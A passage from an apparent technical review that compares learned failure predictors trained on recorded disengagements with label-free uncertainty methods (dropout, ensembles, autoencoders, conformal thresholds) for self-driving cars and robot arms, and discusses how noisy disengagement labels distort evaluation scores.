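Michelmore and colleagues had a better measure, which Kuhn did not test. They trained another network that assigns probabilities to 200 small ranges of steering angle, each 0.25 degrees wide. From repeated runs with dropout they calculated the mutual information:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when the probability is spread over many angles. With only two options, left and right, if every run gives each option 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If half the runs give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, the average prediction is still 50–50 and the first term stays at 0.69. But each run's entropy is now zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. The measure is therefore high when individual runs make confident but conflicting predictions.

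On the same kind of test with the 200 images, mutual information reached an AUC of 0.77. It also predicted crashes in the simulator, and did best about three seconds ahead, catching 73% of them with a false positive rate of 28%. The simulated car was travelling at about 15 mph on a track, so it is unclear whether mutual information would have done as well on real roads, but it was still the obvious candidate for a stronger baseline.

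BMW's recordings also contained the car's planned paths, another source of uncertainty. Kuhn describes the changes between successive plans as the car's disagreement with itself over time. He trained a network on the plans with failure labels but never used the changes as a label-free score, which would have been a generic uncertainty method based on the software that was actually driving. Such a score might well have beaten 0.635, given that Kuhn's simple classifier reached 0.719 from the curvature and length of a single plan.

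Kuhn averaged his own predictions over three seconds and does not mention doing the same for the comparison methods. This can't explain much of the lead, though, because averaging raised the motion network's AUC only from 0.826 to 0.846.

The other obvious difference is that only Kuhn's predictors received failure labels. He acknowledges this and notes that the comparison methods are easier to apply to a new system because they don't need labels. The comparison therefore can't show which approach makes better use of the same information, but it does show what a developer who already has 2,549 disengagements can gain by using them.

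### When the uncertainty comes from the right model

Kuhn also compared learned failure prediction with generic methods on individual perception components and got mixed results. In these tests, the uncertainty estimates came from the monitored model itself or from copies of it, which removes the main weakness of the driving comparison.

One component was semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Kuhn trained a segmentation network on about 16,000 images from A2D2, a public collection of driving images from German cities. He then ran it on another 16,000 images, recorded which pixels it got wrong and trained an error predictor on these mistakes. The error predictor shared the segmentation network's early layers.

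Because the segmentation network got only about 6% of pixels wrong, Kuhn scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that the network got wrong, and recall is the true positive rate. Random guessing would score about 0.06, so these scores can't be compared with the AUCs above.

| Pixels | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Learned error predictor | Error predictor and ensemble |
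| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.373 | 0.408 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| Cars | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Trucks | 0.724 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| Pedestrians | 0.576 | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.608 |

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the learned predictor beat Monte Carlo dropout by 6.7 points overall and the ensemble by 3.2. (The abstract of Kuhn's thesis gives "more than 7%", slightly above the difference in his table.) The learned predictor was also at least five times faster, because it needs one additional pass, while the ensemble needs five and dropout needs ten.

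For pedestrians, both generic methods beat the learned predictor. Dropout mostly flags the borders between objects, while the learned predictor flags whole misclassified patches. Pedestrians have a lot of border for their size, which may be why the generic methods do well on them. Averaging the learned predictor with the ensemble gave the best overall score, so a developer who has failure records may still benefit from an uncertainty method. Kuhn did not try adding one to the BMW predictor.

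Kuhn trained the error predictor on the second 16,000 images, which already had correct labels for every pixel. He could have used them to train a better segmentation network instead. He later avoided this trade-off on Cityscapes, a smaller public data set, by training both networks on the same images. The error predictor again scored higher than the ensemble, 0.673 to 0.538.

The result was reversed for sensor monitoring. The goal was to estimate how well an object detector would work with the current input from a camera or from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Kuhn used 7,481 labelled pairs of images and scans from KITTI, another public driving data set. He ran a detector on each sensor's data separately and measured how much its boxes overlapped with the true positions of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. He counted a reading as a failure if the overlap was below the training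 average.

He then trained a ResNet50 for each sensor to recognise such readings from the raw input. The generic alternative was the detector's confidence, averaged over all the objects it found. These scores are ordinary AUCs.

| Sensor | Trained on failures | Detector's own confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Lidar | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The detector's confidence predicted failures clearly better than the learned predictor did for both sensors. Kuhn concludes that the detector's output contains more information about its performance than the raw input does. The learned predictor also had far fewer examples than in segmentation, where every pixel provides a label. At the failure rates Kuhn gives, it had roughly 1,300 failed camera readings and 1,600 failed lidar scans to learn from, fewer than the 2,000 or so disengagements in the BMW training set.

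The ranking was the same when Kuhn used the estimates to weight each sensor in a combined detector. Average precision for 3D object detection across the easy, moderate and hard test categories rose from 60.2% to 63.1% with the learned predictor and to 65.3% with the confidence scores. But the confidence scores required running a separate detector for each sensor, which increased the time per prediction from 0.37 to 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.43 seconds for the learned predictor. In a moving car, that difference could easily be enough reason to choose the learned predictor, even though it is less accurate.

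The sensor results make the missing test on BMW's own software more important. That software's internal confidence might have predicted failures much better than the five substitute steering networks did, although the segmentation results show that failure labels can also outperform uncertainty from the model whose failures are being predicted.

### Whose failures does the predictor need?

The BMW result supports using failure labels in general better than it supports using labels from one's own system. Kuhn compared predictors trained on BMW's disengagements with generic methods that use no disengagements. He takes his predictors' better results as evidence that it is worth recording the failures of the particular driving system. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because he did not test the intermediate case of a predictor trained on another company's disengagements.

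To separate the two, researchers would need two driving systems, A and B, that used the same cameras and drove the same routes during the same months. They would train one predictor on A's disengagements and another on an equal number of B's, and test both on new disengagements of A from routes in neither training set. Then they would swap the roles of A and B. Safety drivers would need the same instructions in both fleets, because otherwise the labels might differ for reasons unrelated to the software.

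Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generic method scores 0.64 on system A, the predictor trained on B's failures scores 0.86, and the one trained on A's own failures scores 0.90. Having failure labels at all would account for 0.22 of the 0.26 lead, and having A's own labels for only 0.04. A new developer could then get most of the benefit from another system's records. If the predictor trained on B's failures scored just 0.70, the split would be 0.06 and 0.20, and another system's records would help little.

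Whether a failure predictor works on another car may depend on its input. Crowded intersections are difficult for many systems, so a predictor based on images has a fair chance of working on another car. A predictor trained on planned paths would probably transfer less well, because those paths reflect how one planner drives.

Data for such an experiment were scarce. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* cites the lack of public disengagement data as the reason for using BMW's recordings. Fridman and colleagues had collected 6,500 disengagements from Teslas, more than twice BMW's number, and training on those and testing on BMW's would have been a crude first attempt. Because the roads and cameras also differed, a low score would have been hard to interpret, but a high score would have been strong evidence that much of what the BMW predictor learned was not specific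 to BMW.

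## Does the advantage hold in other studies?

The advantage holds only in part, judging by two studies of simulated cars and two of robot arms. On the robot arms, a predictor trained on recorded failures mostly beat methods trained without any, but its lead shrank on unfamiliar tasks. In simulated driving, a deep ensemble of the kind that did badly on BMW's recordings caught nearly every failure. But neither driving study included a predictor trained on failures, so they don't show which approach is better.

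### Simulated cars in bad weather

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle, which warns when the car's camera images no longer resemble those in the training set. They deliberately used no failures, arguing that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown in advance, because developers who knew about them would use them to train a better driving network.

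SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. If x₁ to x_N are the pixel values of the camera image and y₁ to y_N those of the rebuilt one, the failure score is

error = [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_N − y_N)²] / N

averaged over the last few images so that a single odd one doesn't set off the alarm.

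The cars drove at up to 30 mph on three tracks in a simulator made by Udacity, an online school. One of three networks, all trained in sunshine, steered each car. Stocco and Calzana added darkness, rain, snow and fog, which built up and faded over 60 seconds, and recorded when a car hit something or left the road. They looked for an alarm in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best version of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of 526 such windows, or 77%.

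The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside this 77%, but the detailed results show higher rates at the threshold that caught 77% of failures. SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.6% of the windows from sunny laps and 11.9% of the safe windows from laps with altered weather or light, where it produced 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate on sunny laps to 0.2% but caught only 56% of failures.

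DeepRoad, an older method that compares each new image with stored training images, caught 33% at a false positive rate of 9.7% in altered conditions. SelfOracle is clearly better. Its results barely worsened when Stocco and Calzana asked for earlier warnings, up to about six seconds ahead. They warn against reading much into this, because the weather on their tracks changed gradually and the images were unusual long before anything went wrong. SelfOracle may therefore mostly detect bad weather, much as the BMW predictor may partly detect crowded intersections.

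### An ensemble that worked

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on 265 failures from the same simulator. It compares these two methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye, the latter of which examines heat maps of the image areas the steering network relies on. All four methods were trained only on normal driving.

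The failures came from three groups of recordings. Two involved severe or moderate bad weather. In the third, the weather was sunny but the steering network had deliberate faults, such as inadequate training. The table gives averages over the three groups. Recall is again the true positive rate, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Recall, 1 s ahead | Recall, 3 s ahead | Precision, 1 s ahead | Precision, 3 s ahead |
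| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 39% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 25% | 24% |

The ensembles perform much better, mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. According to the abstract, they caught most failures "without any false alarms". This is true of the 50-network ensemble in most of the tests. The ensemble of five is much more practical because it takes 2.5 milliseconds per image, but in severe weather its precision was only 42%, so more than half of its alarms were false.

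Precision also depends on how many safe windows the test contains, so these figures can't be converted into the false alarm rate a driver would experience. Three seconds is also a short warning. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work that found it was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph in this simulator, but a distracted human driver would often need longer.

SelfOracle performed worst on the faulty steering networks. It caught 82% of their failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of five caught 100% and 81%. This makes sense because the road looked just as it had in training and the fault was in the driving. A method that only checks whether the image is familiar has little evidence of a fault until the car has drifted somewhere it shouldn't be.

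### Why not on BMW's roads?

Kuhn's ensemble of five steering networks reached an AUC of only 0.635 with much the same method. His networks were substitutes that had never driven the BMWs, but that alone may not explain the low score. Grewal and colleagues probably used substitutes too, since their simulator recordings came from earlier work and they trained their own ensembles afterwards. Their networks did, however, have the same design as the one that was driving, and came from the same simulator.

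The difference in roads is a better explanation. On an empty track with no junctions, disagreement among five networks probably means that something is wrong, but on city streets it may mean only that the car could turn either way. All the simulated failures were also lane-keeping failures, and lane-keeping is what a steering network does, whereas BMW's disengagements could have any cause.

The safe driving used for comparison also matters. Grewal and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on sunny laps, but most of their failures happened in weather the networks had not been trained on, so an ensemble could score well just by detecting snow. Kuhn's success sequences came from the same six months of test drives as his failures, with the same mixture of snow, rain and sun, so detecting snow would have helped much less.

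These differences suggest that the simulator results overstate how well generic methods would work for a developer testing in city traffic. The BMW comparison is still weak, though, because the ensemble's success shows that a generic method's score depends heavily on whether the kind of uncertainty it measures fits the failures in the test.

### Setting an alarm without any failures

Recorded failures let a developer try several thresholds and count how many failures each one catches. Even without them, the developer can still control false alarms by checking how high the score goes during normal driving.

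Both driving studies set their alarm thresholds by fitting a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve for values above zero) to scores from normal driving. They placed the threshold where only a chosen share of the distribution, such as 5%, lay above it. For one autoencoder, Stocco and Calzana report a fitted shape parameter of 15. With that shape, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error, and a 1% rate puts it at 1.70 times.

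The threshold is reliable only if the fit is good. One version of SelfOracle predicted the next image from the previous ones and separated failures from safe driving with an AUC of 0.915, almost as high as the best version's 0.924. At the nominal 5% setting, however, its threshold was much too high, so it raised practically no false alarms in sunshine but caught just 10% of the failures.

Conformal calibration avoids the curve and uses only the ranking of the scores. The developer records N successful runs that played no part in training and notes the highest score in each. For a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these peaks, where

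k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose nine successful runs have peaks of 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.62, and the developer accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth value, 0.46. If a tenth run succeeds under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, from lowest to highest. The run sets off a false alarm only if its peak ranks ninth or tenth, so the probability is 2 in 10.

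For a target of 5%, the developer needs at least 19 runs to use this method. Nine runs would give k = 10, but there would be no tenth value to use.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a useless score would still meet the guaranteed 20% false-alarm rate while missing most of the failures. The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, which a developer can't assume when the car enters a new city or the first snow falls.

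### Robots that learn only from success

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used conformal calibration in FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robot arms that imitate human demonstrations. They object to training on failures because the same robot can fail in different ways, such as dropping a part early, dropping it late or setting it down crooked. Collecting examples of every kind is expensive, and a classifier trained on some kinds may not recognise others.

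FAIL-Detect first learns a score from successful demonstrations. The most reliable one, called logpZO, comes from a network that turns familiar camera and position data into something close to random noise with a known distribution. When the result doesn't fit that distribution, the situation is unusual. The threshold then changes over the course of a run, because a score that is normal while the robot is reaching for an object may be alarming while it is holding one:

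threshold(t) = m(t) + h × s(t)

Here m(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and s(t) is the typical spread of those scores. Both come from one group of successful runs, and h comes from the largest rise above the average in each run of a second group.

FAIL-Detect's average of true positive and true negative rates was about 76% in simulation and about 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Both figures are a little generous because they use whichever score did best in each test, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. But FAIL-Detect reached them without training on any failures. An alarm counted at any point in the run, so the figures have no lead time like BMW's seven seconds.

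For one type of robot controller, Xu and colleagues calibrated their simulated tests with roughly 750 to 990 successful runs per task. On the real robot they had only 17 to 30, and they used 12 to 23 of those to find h. They aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate, but with 12 runs, even setting h at the highest peak leaves a 1 in 13 (7.7%) chance of a false alarm. Changing the conditions after calibration caused more trouble. When the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand or used one of a different colour, thresholds from the original setting sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating in the new setting helped, but required successful runs from that setting.

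Xu and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained on failures, so their results can't show what the missing failures would have added.

### A direct comparison on robots

*SAFE* (2025) contains such a comparison. It monitors vision-language-action models, large networks that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The predictor is a small network that reads the model's internal activity just before the model chooses an action. Each training run has a single label, success or failure, as each of BMW's sequences does.

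The researchers trained it on some tasks and tested it on new runs of those tasks and on tasks left out of training. The table compares the better of its two versions with the best of the methods that used no failures in training. Those methods measure the model's uncertainty about its output, the spread among several proposed actions, or changes from one plan to the next. All scores are AUCs.

| Model and test | Seen tasks: with failures | Seen tasks: without | Unseen tasks: with failures | Unseen tasks: without |
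| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.727 | 0.628 | 0.735 | 0.654 |
| π₀-FAST, simulated | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| π₀, simulated | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π₀ (another version), simulated | 0.895 | 0.692 | 0.848 | 0.737 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.868 | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.535 |

On seen tasks in simulation, the failure-trained predictor leads in three comparisons and ties in one. On unseen tasks it leads in two, and the other two differences are too small to be meaningful because scores varied by 5 to 12 points depending on which tasks the researchers held back. Its lead is largest on the real robot, but its score also drops most there, from 0.868 to 0.642. Part of that lead is due to weaker competing methods, because those that compare several proposed actions were too slow to run on the robot.

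The comparison is not entirely clean, because the researchers chose the settings for every method using labelled runs, so even the methods in the "without" columns benefited indirectly from recorded failures. They also tested a version of logpZO that used failures, training one model on successes and another on failures and taking the difference. Its average AUC of 0.710 on unseen tasks therefore doesn't measure how well FAIL-Detect's original version performs. The two papers' results for logpZO may differ because Xu and colleagues trained it for one task at a time, on camera and position data, while *SAFE* applied it to many tasks at once and to the model's internal activity.

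For π₀-FAST in simulation, the predictor flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, before the arm had done anything wrong. The predictor may have learned which situations are difficult, as with crowded intersections.

The numbers don't carry over to driving. A robot's run has a clear beginning, end and outcome, and many of these models failed in about half their runs. A 5% false alarm rate per run is acceptable for a robot that can stop and try again, but if a car produced false alarms in 5% of ten-second stretches, the driver would get 18 an hour.

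### Which conditions favour recorded failures?

Recorded failures help most when the next failure resembles the previous ones. BMW's test set was favourable because its failures came from the same cars and the same area as the training set. The failure-trained predictor's advantage shrank when a robot arm was given a new task, even though failures on a new task may resemble earlier ones, as a dropped cup may look much like a dropped ball. In one simulated test, the advantage disappeared. Generic methods don't depend on previous failures, but unfamiliar conditions can still ruin their thresholds, as happened with the towels.

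The simulator would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a predictor on failures in rain and fog, test it in snow, and run an ensemble on the same laps. They could then repeat the test, leaving out each kind of weather in turn. The safe driving would also have to include snow, so that the predictor couldn't succeed just by recognising bad weather.

Access to the driving model's internals helps both approaches. Ensembles need copies of the network, or similar networks, and they found the faulty steering networks that SelfOracle often missed. But internal access doesn't guarantee a good uncertainty score. In *SAFE*, the probabilities the models assigned to their own outputs were often little better than guessing, while a small network trained on failures did much better using the same models' internal activity. A developer who can't see inside the system is left with checks for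 unfamiliar input or a predictor like BMW's. The BMW predictor looks like the better choice in city traffic, where many failures happen on ordinary-looking streets.

The robot predictor also learned from surprisingly few failures. Judging by the success rates and how the researchers divided the runs, it had roughly 100 failed runs for OpenVLA, 85 for π₀-FAST and 30 for π₀ in the first three simulated tests. It had no advantage on seen tasks for π₀, which fits the idea that a predictor needs a certain number of failures before it outperforms the generic methods, although the three models differ in other ways too. A car developer without access to the driving model's internals will probably need more failures, because its predictor would have to learn from camera images, as BMW's image network did, what the robot predictor could read from a model that had already interpreted the scene. Until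 the developer has enough failures, a few dozen successful drives are enough to set a generic method's first threshold, as long as conditions stay the same.

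## What does a disengagement record label, and what does it miss?

A disengagement record shows that someone in the car or a software check ended automated driving. A predictor trained on such records learns to forecast disengagements, which amounts to forecasting danger only if the disengagements were justified.

Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash. BMW's safety drivers took over when they considered a situation too dangerous or too complex. "Too complex" is a broad criterion, so a driver may take over at a crowded intersection that the car was about to handle well, and the record then counts as a failure there.

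### If nobody had taken over

Four quite different situations end up with the same label.

| Without the takeover, the car would have... | Example | Should a predictor warn? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| crashed | The car fails to brake for a vehicle cutting in | Yes |
| broken a rule or got stuck | The car gives up on a lane change and stops in the road | Yes |
| coped | The driver is too nervous to let the car turn left through a gap in traffic | Usually not |
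| carried on as before, because the takeover had nothing to do with its driving | The driver's shift is over | No |

Drivers have described taking over when the car might have handled the situation itself. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users reported intervening before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car. One driver, faced with a left turn through oncoming traffic, was "just not willing to find out" how the car would do it. Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, but nobody can tell from the recording alone. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) gives a clearer example, in which the system slowed for bends to keep the ride comfortable and a driver pressed the accelerator to go faster.

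The largest count of takeovers comes from ordinary cars with Level 2 systems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and sorted them by what the car was doing. Drivers were turning in 4,192 cases, changing lanes in 2,581 and stopping for a traffic light or sign in 3,090. Another 254 were unclear. The other 6,329, or 38%, happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. A predictor trained on all of these records would mostly predict when drivers are about to turn, change lanes or stop. BMW's prototypes drove through intersections by themselves, so their records presumably contain far fewer takeovers of this kind.

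Even among the takeovers on a continuing course, few came close to a crash. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the five seconds after the takeover, it fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 cases with a valid measurement (about 4%). But the driver was already in control by then, and braking may have kept the vehicles from getting much closer to a crash. As Wang and Zhou point out, their data can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

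### Failures that nobody noticed

The opposite error occurs when the car fails and the safety driver doesn't take over. Kuhn drew his success sequences at random from undisrupted driving, so a sequence could be labeled a success even if the car followed too closely while the driver was looking in the mirror, or the driver saw the problem and chose not to intervene.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) attributes both kinds of error to imperfect human supervision and adds that drivers' ability to supervise changes as the system develops. A driver who has come to trust the car may react later. Unnoticed failures could then make up a growing share of all failures, even as the car improves.

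Most driving is safe, so random selection should pick up only a few unnoticed failures. Those few are still harmful, because training lowers the predicted failure probability in situations where neither the car nor a trained human caught the failure.

Crash reports show some of what disengagement records leave out. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) breaks 168 crashes reported in California from 2015 to 2019 into ordered events, such as "car slows down" or "other vehicle merges left". In 127 of them, the car was still driving itself at the time of the collision, so a data set built only from disengagements would miss them. Many of these 127 may be of little use for judging the car's driving, though, because in 92% of the 168 crashes another road user ran into the test car, often after it had stopped.

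The other 41 crashes did include a disengagement. Of these disengagements, 19 were precautionary takeovers by the operator, 16 were a reaction to someone else's reckless behaviour, three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned tests and one was an operator's mistake. A developer who deleted takeovers marked "precaution" while cleaning a data set would lose the 19 that ended in a collision.

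Song and colleagues also looked at the events before and after each disengagement. A disengagement was the next event 44% of the time after a test car slowed down, and 43% of the time after it merged to the right. They suggest that the operators may have been uncomfortable with what the car was doing. This makes BMW's data harder to interpret, because its cars began to brake harder about six seconds before a disengagement, and that braking could have been a reaction to trouble or could itself have made the safety driver uneasy.

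A collision was the next event after the disengagement in 68% of cases. The sample contains only crashes, so this figure is not the risk that a disengagement leads to a crash. Song and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Favarò and colleagues of one crash for every 178 disengagements. The sample leaves out the takeovers that prevented a crash. A developer would need to count those to find out how often a disengagement meant real danger.

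A human takeover does not guarantee safety either. The test car hit another road user or an object in ten of the 168 crashes, and nine of those ten came after a disengagement. The event sequences don't show whether those nine crashes were already unavoidable or the takeover made things worse.

### The driver's habits and the company's rules

Suppose two safety drivers supervise identical cars. One takes over at 30 of every 1,000 junctions and the other at 10, only because the first is more cautious. If the cautious driver works in the city centre and the other in the suburbs, the predictor will estimate that failures are three times as likely at junctions in the centre. Company instructions can have the same effect. If drivers must always take over outside schools, the data will contain a consistent pattern of recorded failures outside schools, even if the car has never made a mistake there.

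*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the instructions given to safety drivers in Las Vegas who sat in cars that other people drove remotely. The safety driver had to step in if the remote driver broke a traffic rule, created a potentially unsafe situation or did something other than what they had announced. The last rule can lead to a takeover even when the manoeuvre itself is harmless.

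The 25 remote drivers covered about 14,300 km, and Hans and Adamy analysed 183 interventions. The intervention rate fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km, so the records also depend on the supervised driver's experience. Hans and Adamy kept only interventions that they considered appropriate and that resulted from the remote driver's mistakes, excluding technical faults and misbehaviour by other road users. That makes sense for planning a training course, but a failure predictor also needs the excluded cases, because a driver wants a warning whatever the cause.

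A developer can measure how much drivers differ by showing several of them the same recordings and asking when each would have taken over. The developer can also test the predictor on drivers whose records were not used to train it, as Wang and Zhou did with their models of braking and disengagement. Kuhn does not report results by driver.

The data can also include the driver's movements. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began before the system registered the disengagement. A predictor given those moments could score well just by detecting that the driver was already braking or steering. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than one time step in BMW's recordings, so this can't explain warnings several seconds ahead. It could slightly inflate the scores at the end of a sequence, and leaving out the last half-second would show by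 how much.

### When the car's own checks decide

Automatic disengagements don't depend on how nervous the driver is. According to Kuhn, they can occur when the car gets too close to another vehicle, detects objects with too little confidence or receives poor sensor data. Their weakness is that a predictor trained on them learns to forecast when the car will fail its existing checks.

Predicting that a check will fail is still useful, because it might give the driver several seconds to prepare, while the failure itself gives none. But the prediction adds little protection against failures that the checks don't cover. If a check is too sensitive and hands back control when nothing is wrong, the predictor will learn to predict those false alarms too.

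In a manual disengagement, the car would otherwise have kept going. Kuhn considers these disengagements more safety-critical than automatic ones and suggests separating the two types in future work, but his BMW results pool them. The combined predictor flagged about 86% of the 262 failures in the test set seven seconds ahead. If 160 of those failures had been automatic and 102 manual, it could have reached that rate by flagging 155 of the automatic ones (97%) and 71 of the manual ones (70%), or by flagging 86% of each type. The second predictor would be much more useful to a developer who wanted to catch what the car misses.

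Separate results for automatic and manual disengagements would also make fleets easier to compare. In Californian data that Song and colleagues review, drivers initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements between 2014 and 2016, but only 25% in a later study's sample. If one type is easier to predict, a change in the mix alone will change the pooled score. Training a predictor on automatic disengagements and testing it on manual ones would also be useful, because a high score would suggest that both types have the same early signs.

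### How wrong labels distort the scores

This example uses invented error rates for a test set of 1,000 failure records and 1,000 success records. In 200 of the failure records, the takeover was unnecessary. In 20 of the success records, the car made a dangerous mistake that nobody noticed. The set therefore contains 820 real failures and 1,180 stretches of safe driving.

Predictor A detects danger, so it flags 90% of real failures and 10% of safe driving, regardless of how they are labelled. Predictor B has learned when drivers tend to take over, so it flags 90% of takeovers, including needless ones, and 10% of everything else.

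| | True positive rate, measured | True positive rate, actual | False positive rate, measured | False positive rate, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor A | 74% | 90% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Predictor B | 90% | 88% | 10% | 24% |

A's measured true positive rate is only 74% because A correctly gives no alarm for most of the needless takeovers, and the test counts each of these as a miss. B looks better on both measures, so a developer who trusted the labels would wrongly choose it, even though it gives more than twice as many false alarms as A on this set.

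For a predictor like A, which treats a mislabelled record like any other record of its true kind, the distortion follows a simple rule. If a is the share of wrong labels among the failure records and b the share among the success records, then

measured true positive rate = (1 − a) × actual true positive rate + a × actual false positive rate

measured false positive rate = (1 − b) × actual false positive rate + b × actual true positive rate

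measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (actual AUC − 0.5)

With the error rates above, even a perfect detector of danger would have a measured AUC of only 0.89. BMW's combined predictor reached 0.956. For a predictor like A, that score is possible only if a and b add up to less than 9%. So either BMW's labels were quite accurate, or the predictor had partly learned to recognise needless takeovers too. The second explanation is plausible because drivers took over in situations they found too complex, and the image network recognised crowded intersections well.

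### Review by people

The most direct way to clean the records is to have people review them. Wang and Zhou used simple rules to flag turns, lane changes and stops, then had reviewers check the video and vehicle data. To test the labels, team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and 79.4% of the new labels matched. Some matches happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.53, which is not very high for categories that describe visible manoeuvres. Reviewers would probably agree less on whether a car would have coped, because that is harder to judge.

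Drivers can also record their reasons. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, drivers explained each takeover aloud afterward, and the researchers labeled the explanations by hand, marking unclear cases as "unknown". A spoken reason can reveal that the driver was merely impatient, which front-camera video would not. Neither method finds unnoticed failures unless someone also reviews a sample of the uninterrupted driving, and all of this work takes paid hours.

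### Replay in simulation

A developer can estimate what the car would have done by simulating the scene from just before the takeover and leaving the driving software in control.

Other road users are difficult to simulate in a replay. If they follow their recorded paths, they can't react when the simulated car does something different. A vehicle behind may hit it because that vehicle had no reason to brake in the recording. If the simulator lets them react, they may no longer do what caused the disengagement. A replay based on recorded object positions also gives the software perfect information about its surroundings, so it won't reproduce a failure that happened because the car overlooked something.

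A cautious developer would therefore run each scene many times with varied behaviour and use the results as a graded label. If y is the share of runs that end badly, the loss for training becomes

loss = −y × ln(P) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)

Kuhn used this loss with y set to 1 or 0. If 30 of 100 runs end in a crash or a stuck car, y is 0.3, and the loss is lowest when the predicted failure probability P is also 0.3. The record then counts as a risky situation instead of a certain failure.

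### Looking for a reason automatically

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to explain disengagements without human reviewers. To improve the driving policy, the software that decides how the car drives, they want to discard "casual" takeovers that don't reflect the policy's mistakes. They analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, sorted the critical ones into four classes and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA, a driving simulator.

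DRARL looks for a road user who did something unexpected. For each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle in the recording, it works as follows:

1. A network trained on the policy's past driving generates 1,000 positions where that road user might be one second later.
2. A statistical method turns these points into a smooth probability distribution.
3. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, DRARL treats the behaviour as outside the policy's experience.
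4. The first such moment marks the start of the reason for the disengagement, and the takeover marks its end. If no road user did anything unexpected, DRARL discards the case as casual.

In one example, a pedestrian who would normally have given way sped up instead. In another, DRARL ruled out the parked cars and most of the traffic and picked out a vehicle that had suddenly cut in.

The method recognised 2,221 of 2,400 casual cases, or 92.5%. When Zhou and colleagues considered only road users within 20 metres, the number of errors fell from 179 to 7. However, the researchers took these cases from frames of normal driving, rather than from real takeovers, and assumed them to be casual disengagements. A real needless takeover probably happens in a more unusual scene that gives a nervous driver some reason for concern. The 20-metre limit also excludes road users that a car travelling at 50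 km/h could reach in just over 1.4 seconds.

The error rate may also be higher for a whole recording than for a single frame. DRARL keeps a case if any road user looks unexpected at any moment, and ten seconds contain 20 frames at half-second spacing. If 7.5% of frames gave a false reason independently of one another, 79% of casual recordings would contain at least one. With the 20-metre limit, the figure would be about 6%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figures would be lower. A test on complete recordings of real takeovers would be much more informative.

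Zhou and colleagues also tested takeovers that the policy did not cause. They placed rubbish in the path of a simulated car whose perception system failed to detect it, and used a second planner that could detect the rubbish to stand in for the human driver. DRARL correctly found no policy-related reason in 568 of 600 frames, or 94.7%. Discarding these cases would be a serious mistake for a failure predictor, because a car about to hit something it hasn't detected needs a warning more than almost any other.

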